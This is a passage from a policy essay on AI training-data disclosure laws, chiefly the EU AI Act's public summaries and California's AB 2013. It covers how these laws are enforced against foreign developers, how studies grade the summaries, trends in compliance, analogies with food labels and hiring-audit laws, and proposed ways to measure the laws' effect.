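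A better-drafted law would override a state duty only once an equivalent federal duty applied. It could also let state attorneys general enforce the federal standard. Developers would then have one set of rules, and states could keep enforcing them if the federal agency stopped.

### Developers with no local office

The AI Act applies to any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based. Article 54 requires a developer outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU before putting a model on the market there. The representative must check that the technical documentation exists, keep a copy for ten years and answer the AI Office's questions. If the developer breaks the rules, the representative must resign and tell the office why.

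This gives the regulator an address and documents, but not necessarily any money. Article 101 allows fines on the developer, not on its representative, and courts generally don't collect foreign governments' penalties. If a developer has no offices, bank accounts or paying customers in the EU, the regulator may be unable to collect a €15 million fine. A legislature could require such a developer to deposit a sum or provide a bank guarantee before release. The Rome court did something similar when it suspended OpenAI's fine during the appeal on condition that the company guaranteed the full amount.

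Free and open-source models create a larger gap. Their developers must publish a training summary, but they don't need an EU representative unless the model poses systemic risk. So the Commission may have nobody in the EU to ask when a summary is missing. Chinese developers, several of which release their models as downloadable files, seem to have published almost no summaries. Some may be using the extra time the Act gives older models.

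A regulator can block an app much more easily than it can block model weights. Italy has kept DeepSeek's service out of its market for failing to engage with the GDPR, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can still run the model. The regulator then has to look for companies within its jurisdiction. Under the European Commission's guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU from its release, a European company that builds the model into a product and sells it there counts as the model's provider. But that company can't write an accurate summary of the training data, because it never saw the data.

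Hosting websites are a more practical target. A law could require them to show on each model's page whether the developer has published a summary, and public bodies could refuse to buy products built on models without one. These measures wouldn't remove any copies of a model, but they would give developers that want business customers a stronger reason to publish a summary.

### Leaving the market

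A developer can also avoid a disclosure law by withholding its product. In 2024 Meta said it would not release its next models for text and images in the EU because the rules there were too unpredictable. OpenAI closed ChatGPT in Italy for only about four weeks before it accepted the Garante's conditions.

The threat to leave is most credible from a company with few customers in the market. Northgate sells €2.5 billion a year in the EU, so it would lose far more by leaving than the €100 million it gains from secrecy. A developer that earns only €20 million there would do better to leave. A company that fears lawsuits at home may also want to leave, since an American author can read a summary published for Europeans. Legislators can make leaving less attractive by keeping duties light for small developers and asking for information that other countries already require.

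### Pressure from other governments

When a regulator fines a foreign company, that company's government may take its side. The day before the Commission announced its fine on X, Jahangir reports, US Vice President JD Vance accused the EU of "attacking American companies over garbage." A week earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said the EU must change its digital rules to get lower tariffs on steel and aluminium. The administration also tightened checks on visa applicants who had worked in content moderation or fact-checking. Later that month it barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner most closely associated with the Digital Services Act, from entering the country.

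The Commission imposed the fine anyway. Mathias Vermeulen, of the law firm AWO, told Jahangir that pressure inside the EU still influenced enforcement more than American politics did. President Macron of France had complained that cases were moving too slowly, and the European Parliament was considering an inquiry into whether the Commission had been forceful enough. But without a published explanation of how the fine was calculated, outsiders can't tell whether the tariff talks affected the amount.

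The Commission is especially exposed to this pressure because it also negotiates the EU's trade deals. A separate enforcement agency would help, but the member states would probably have to change the EU treaties to make it fully independent. In the meantime, the Commission could publish a formula for its fines and set deadlines for each stage of a case, which would make it easier to notice if a trade dispute had delayed a decision or reduced a penalty.

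## Measure compliance and effect

The number of documents developers publish under a disclosure law is weak evidence of compliance or effect, though it is the easiest thing to count. A developer can publish a document that answers none of the law's questions, and even complete answers may change nothing.

### Grading a summary

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) sets out a method for grading the public summaries that the EU requires. The method turns the official template into 242 questions, most of them about a single field. An evaluator scores each answer 1 if it is sufficient, 0.5 if it is partly sufficient and 0 if it is missing or unusable, then multiplies the score by the question's weight. For example, the date of the last update is worth 1 point, while the list of crawled domains is worth 100 points across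 four questions.

Each question tests one of six qualities. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up the transparency score, which measures how well the developer supplied the information. Accessibility and comprehension make up the usefulness score, which measures whether readers can obtain and understand it. Questions that don't apply aren't scored, so a developer that used no synthetic text isn't penalized for leaving those fields blank. Optional fields count, which rewards developers that go beyond the minimum.

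Suppose Northgate, the imaginary developer of Heron, lists all 2 million domains that the template requires. But it ranks some of them wrongly, makes readers register before they can download the list, and supplies it as scanned pages that no software can search. An evaluator might score the field like this:

| Question | Quality | Score | Points out of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the developer list the most relevant domains, as required? | Completeness | 1 | 25 |
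| Is the list accurate? | Correctness | 0.5 | 12.5 |
| Is it easy to access? | Accessibility | 0.5 | 12.5 |
| Is it in a readable format? | Comprehension | 0 | 0 |

Northgate earns 37.5 of the 50 transparency points for this field, but only 12.5 of the 50 usefulness points.

The domain list can change a developer's overall grade. SpeakLeash, an open collaboration that built a Polish model called Bielik, published a summary whose scores imply zero on all four of these questions. The summary scored 71.1% for usefulness, and would have scored 89.6% with full marks for this one field.

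A regulator that adopts the method should first decide how to calculate the scores. The paper describes averaging the six qualities and then the template's sections, but its published figures match a simpler calculation that pools all the points. For crawled data, pooling gives Bielik a usefulness score of 51%, while averaging would give it 34%.

### The first five documents

In January 2026 Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz looked for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found none. They found four from smaller developers and a Microsoft document with a similar structure.

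| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

The Swiss AI Initiative filled in every field for Apertus and marked the ones that didn't apply, so readers could tell a "no" from an omission. It lost a few points for including irrelevant detail. Microsoft left out whole sections for Phi-4, including the one on user data. Where the template asks about data from the web, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". However, Microsoft released Phi-4 before August 2025, so no summary is due until August 2027, and it never called the document a public summary.

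*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) argues that if small teams can publish a good summary, well-funded companies can too. This is persuasive evidence that large companies are able to do the paperwork, but the small teams had less to hide, since several of them promote their models as open and trained mainly on public datasets.

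A high grade also doesn't mean that a summary is true or that readers learn much from it. One question, worth 20 points, is whether the developer left out any large public dataset, and nobody can answer that by reading the summary. The template calls for very little information about licensed data, so Bria AI, which trained only on such data, could earn an A for usefulness without naming a single licensor.

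The scoring needs more testing. One evaluator scored each document and another checked the result, and they recorded no disagreements. Having two people score each document separately would have better shown how much the grades depend on the evaluator. The researchers also acknowledge, as a limitation, that they chose the weights without asking authors, publishers or regulators which fields matter to them.

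### What developers published by August

The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, which Blankvoort and Pandit work with, repeated the search when the AI Office gained its power to fine. By 7 August, the lab had found 39 summaries and graded 38 of them, according to its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). It judged that 20 more models needed a summary. Most transparency grades were C, and most usefulness grades were between C- and D.

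The most serious fault was that no developer had named the websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. Without these lists, nobody can test Open Future's claim that the large developers all train on much the same public text. If a developer copied a novelist's website, she also loses her best chance of finding it in a summary.

Other omissions make it harder for people to protect their work. Most developers said they used Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, but didn't say which dated versions, so website owners can't look up whether their pages were included. Mistral didn't name its crawler, so website owners can't single it out for blocking. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain methods to filter illegal content, but didn't say whether it had used them. xAI didn't mention child sexual abuse material in its answer about illegal content.

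It was often unclear which models a summary covered. Google published one document for a whole family of models, despite significant differences in how it trained them. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. The omission could be legitimate if Sol is a version of Luna, but OpenAI hadn't explained it.

The researchers also had trouble finding the documents. They found the Google, Anthropic and Mistral pages by accident, and OpenAI's document was on a general help page about the AI Act. An author with only one evening to search would probably have given up. The lab recommends a central registry.

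By late 2026 the AI Accountability Lab had extended its search, and its running tally, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries, 64 of them graded. Of the graded summaries, 46 got a C or C+ for transparency, and 27 got a D+ or worse for usefulness. The 27 included every graded summary from OpenAI and Anthropic. Nearly all the top grades went to small developers, many of them European.

The tally also lists 46 models without a summary, including four from IBM, which had the highest score in the history of the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The lab may have missed IBM's summaries. If it didn't, a company can be very open in its voluntary reports without filing the summary the law requires.

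### Whether the threat of fines caused the rise

The number of known summaries rose from five to 80 within a year, during which the AI Office gained its power to fine. But different people made the counts, using different search methods.

| When | Count | Who counted | How they searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 5 documents, including Microsoft's | Blankvoort and colleagues | Search engines, chatbots, the sites of six large developers, and an index of open models |
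| Around July 2026 | 11 models from 7 developers | Maynard | Partly by working back from an academic survey and from model pages on Hugging Face |
| 7 August 2026 | 39 summaries, 20 models missing | AI Accountability Lab | A longer manual search |
| Late 2026 | 80 summaries, 46 models missing | AI Accountability Lab | Continued searching, with an appeal to readers for tips |

Maynard, who was building a dataset of the summaries, reports the July figure in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*. Maynard's list doesn't include Bria AI's summary, which Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz had found in January. Part of the increase from 11 to 39 may therefore come from better searching. Maynard also counted models, while the lab counted summaries, and one summary can cover several models.

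New releases also raise the total, because every model that reaches the EU market needs a summary. The share of models with one is therefore a better measure than the total. By August the lab had found 39 summaries and judged 20 missing, a share of about 66%. By late 2026 the figures were 80 and 46, or about 63%. About a dozen of the 80 are for older Microsoft models, such as Phi-1 and Phi-2, that don't need a summary until August 2027. Without them the share is about 60%. The figures are rough, but they suggest that compliance stopped improving after August even though the total doubled.

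The threat of fines probably did make the largest developers publish. In December 2025 OpenAI, Google and Mistral had each published only a few sentences about their training data, and in March 2026 the leading companies still had not published proper summaries. Shortly before the power to fine began, Maynard's count included Google, Meta and OpenAI. Maynard found nothing from Anthropic, Mistral or xAI, but all three were in the lab's count by 7 August. A company that wanted to avoid a fine at the least cost would publish at about that time. Earlier pressure from the AI Office is a less likely explanation, because Mätzler, who represents developers, describes the office's approach before August as "very cooperative".

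The office's formal requests may have had an effect too. In early August the lab could find a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. The lab's later list, compiled after the requests of 24 August, also includes DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance. This is weak evidence that the requests worked, because the companies may already have been preparing their summaries.

Knowing when each summary first appeared would resolve much of this uncertainty, and web archives may show those dates. A cluster of summaries in the last week of July would be much better evidence of deterrence than any of these totals.

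### What developers published in California

AB 2013 has no template, so evaluators can grade disclosures only against its list of twelve items. Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) compares the disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic, which were among the first. Both companies addressed all twelve items, but neither named a dataset. OpenAI wrote that some of its data "may be protected by copyright". Anthropic wrote that it collects public web pages with its own crawler, while OpenAI didn't explain how it collects them.

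In *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, Johnston checked the disclosure against the statute. Johnston suspects that a chatbot wrote the disclosure, partly because a detection tool classified it as entirely AI-generated, but its gaps matter more than who wrote it.

| What AB 2013 asks for | What Anthropic answered | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The number of data points, in ranges if necessary | "Billions of tokens", plus images and multimedia | A usable range: Meta used 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3 in 2024 |
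| When the data was collected | It varies, and each model's own documentation gives the period for public data | The period, which the documentation for Claude Opus 4.7 doesn't give |
| When the developer first used the data | No dates | The dates |
| Whether it includes aggregate consumer information | It may, if the public or acquired data does | A yes or no |

These four answers might earn 0.5, 0, 0 and 0.5 on the scale that Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz use. Johnston also points out that the document mentions web pages and third-party data, but not the printed books that Anthropic bought and scanned or the pirated ones it downloaded. Johnston still thinks it may be the best of its kind, because OpenAI and xAI were similarly vague and wrote less.

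The same company can give a more specific answer when a form requires one. OpenAI told Californians only that it used data from users. In its EU summary, according to Maynard, it ticked "yes" for user data and said the data came from products such as ChatGPT and Codex. California's privacy disclosures also had no standard format, and Shen and colleagues note that critics called them "functionally useless".

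Vague disclosures can also spread. Goodwin expects other developers to base their own on these early examples, and California has not yet said that they fall short. A regulator should therefore review the first few disclosures quickly and publish its objections before other developers copy the vague ones.

### Food labels and hiring algorithms

Nutrition labels show how a single measure of compliance can mislead. American food makers have printed nutrition facts in a standard format for decades, so a count of labels would show nearly full compliance. But in 1994, 48% of sampled products had wrong vitamin figures. According to Shen and colleagues, the Food and Drug Administration and the Department of Agriculture, which share responsibility for food labels, both then gave up trying to verify labels by random sampling. Without such tests, neither agency can tell whether accuracy has improved.

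American consumers can't sue under federal law over a false label, but competitors can. The juice maker POM Wonderful won the right in the Supreme Court to sue Coca-Cola over a drink sold as pomegranate and blueberry juice that contained very little of either, though a jury later sided with Coca-Cola. AI developers could in principle police each other the same way, but they would probably be reluctant, because accusing a rival of hiding pirated books would invite questions about their own training data.

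Food labels seem to have changed what companies sell. *A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors and Industry Practices* (Shangguan et al., 2019), a review of 60 studies from several countries, found that labelling was associated with a 64% fall in the artificial trans fat in products and a 9% fall in salt. Some of the fall in trans fat may have had other causes, such as bad publicity. A food label gives a number that shoppers can compare and manufacturers can lower by changing the recipe. An AI training summary contains no such number, so a developer that bought licences for all its books would tick the same box as one that licensed a single collection.

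By contrast, few of the disclosures required by New York City's Local Law 144 can be found. Since July 2023, employers that use software to screen candidates have had to get a yearly independent audit for race and sex bias, publish a summary of the results, and notify applicants. The audit reports an "impact ratio", which is the rate at which the software selects one group divided by the rate for the group with the highest rate. If the software selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. In American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination.

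*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) measured employers' compliance by having 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the audit and the notice, as a job applicant would. The students found audits from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%).

The study couldn't establish whether those figures reflect mass disobedience, because the law covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its software does. An employer that published nothing might have been breaking the law, using no such software, or using software it considered exempt. The researchers called this "null compliance". Nearly all the audits they found reported ratios above 0.8, possibly because employers with worse results decided that the law didn't apply to them.

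In December 2025, New York State's comptroller reported that the city agency responsible for enforcement had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

The same uncertainty arises under the AI Act when a developer publishes no summary for a model because it decides that the model is old enough to wait until 2027 or is covered by another model's summary. A law can remove most of this uncertainty by requiring a developer that thinks a model needs no summary of its own to file one signed sentence giving the reason. Researchers could then count the models with neither a summary nor a reason, and the regulator could penalise false reasons.

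### Who has used the disclosures

So far, the main readers of AI disclosures have been people who study them. The AI Accountability Lab grades them, Maynard compares them, and lawyers advise clients on how to write them. The AI Office has also asked developers about their training data summaries. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* says the summaries should help copyright holders assess whether developers met the conditions for mining their work. Website owners can't begin that assessment without a list of crawled domains.

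So far, developers have mostly changed their paperwork. Large developers now publish summaries that they didn't publish a year ago. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz sent their findings to the four developers whose summaries they had graded, and only the Apertus team replied, promising to take the criticism into account next time. The lab gave the summary for the next version, Apertus v1.5, a B+ for transparency, down from the original's A.

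None of this shows that a developer paid an author, dropped a dataset or obeyed an opt-out because of a disclosure law. The best-documented changes in how developers treat other people's data had other causes. Anthropic agreed to pay authors after they sued, and OpenAI let Europeans object to training after Italy ordered it to stop using their data.

It may be too early to expect more. Most of the summaries are only a few months old, and a developer that began avoiding pirated books in August might not release the resulting model until 2027. A rule can also work before anyone reads the disclosure, if a company's lawyers reject a dataset because they would have to name it, but the public would see no evidence of that decision.

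Orr (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that lists of data won't make developers accountable while the practices, standards and reasoning behind their choices stay hidden. This is a fair criticism of a summary that says only "web pages". But the name of a dataset is very useful to an author who wants to be paid, even if she never learns why the developer chose it.

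### A study that could tell

To find out whether disclosure changes conduct, researchers need to measure something other than the disclosures. Website logs are a good source because they show whether a crawler returns after the site owner has told it to stay away. Licensing deals and the sources used for the next model would also show any change.

They also need a fair comparison, which the EU template's top-10% cut-off for listing crawled domains could provide. In Northgate's crawl of 20 million domains, the list would end at the site ranked 2,000,000, although the next site is otherwise almost the same. Researchers could compare the 10,000 sites just above the cut-off with the 10,000 just below it, a method called regression discontinuity.

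Suppose that within six months 260 of the listed sites blocked Northgate's crawler, compared with 200 of the unlisted ones. If listing made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance in only about one in 200 such studies, so the list probably caused some owners to act. The researchers could also check whether the crawler obeyed the blocks and whether Northgate offered any of the owners a licensing deal.

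If the two groups behaved the same way, the owners might not know about the list. To test this, researchers could email a randomly chosen half of the listed owners to tell them they were on it. If only the owners who received the email acted, the information would be useful but badly delivered, and a searchable registry with automatic alerts might fix that. If neither half acted, the list would be doing little for the people it is meant to help.

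Such a study would cover only websites near the cut-off. It would show nothing about a novelist whose book is in a small dataset, and very large platforms might respond differently. It also can't begin until developers publish their lists. Researchers would also need the ranking of websites just below the cut-off, which the AI Office would have to request from developers and share in confidence.

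Testing the effect of enforcement on developers is harder because there are so few of them. The AI Office can't review every poor summary at once, so it could choose at random which 15 of 30 developers to review first. After six months, researchers would compare how many in each group had improved. Even if nine of the reviewed developers improved and only three of the others did, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 6% of the time. Developers still waiting for a review might also improve because they expect one, which would make the reviews look less effective than they were. Maynard's *EU AI Act — AI training-data transparency* records each summary field by field, which would help researchers spot changes such as a developer's first licensing deal.

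Researchers also need records of how developers behaved before a duty began. It is mostly too late to collect them for new models, but the deadline for older models is not until August 2027. A group of publishers could start saving its crawler logs now, at almost no cost, and have more than half a year of records by then.
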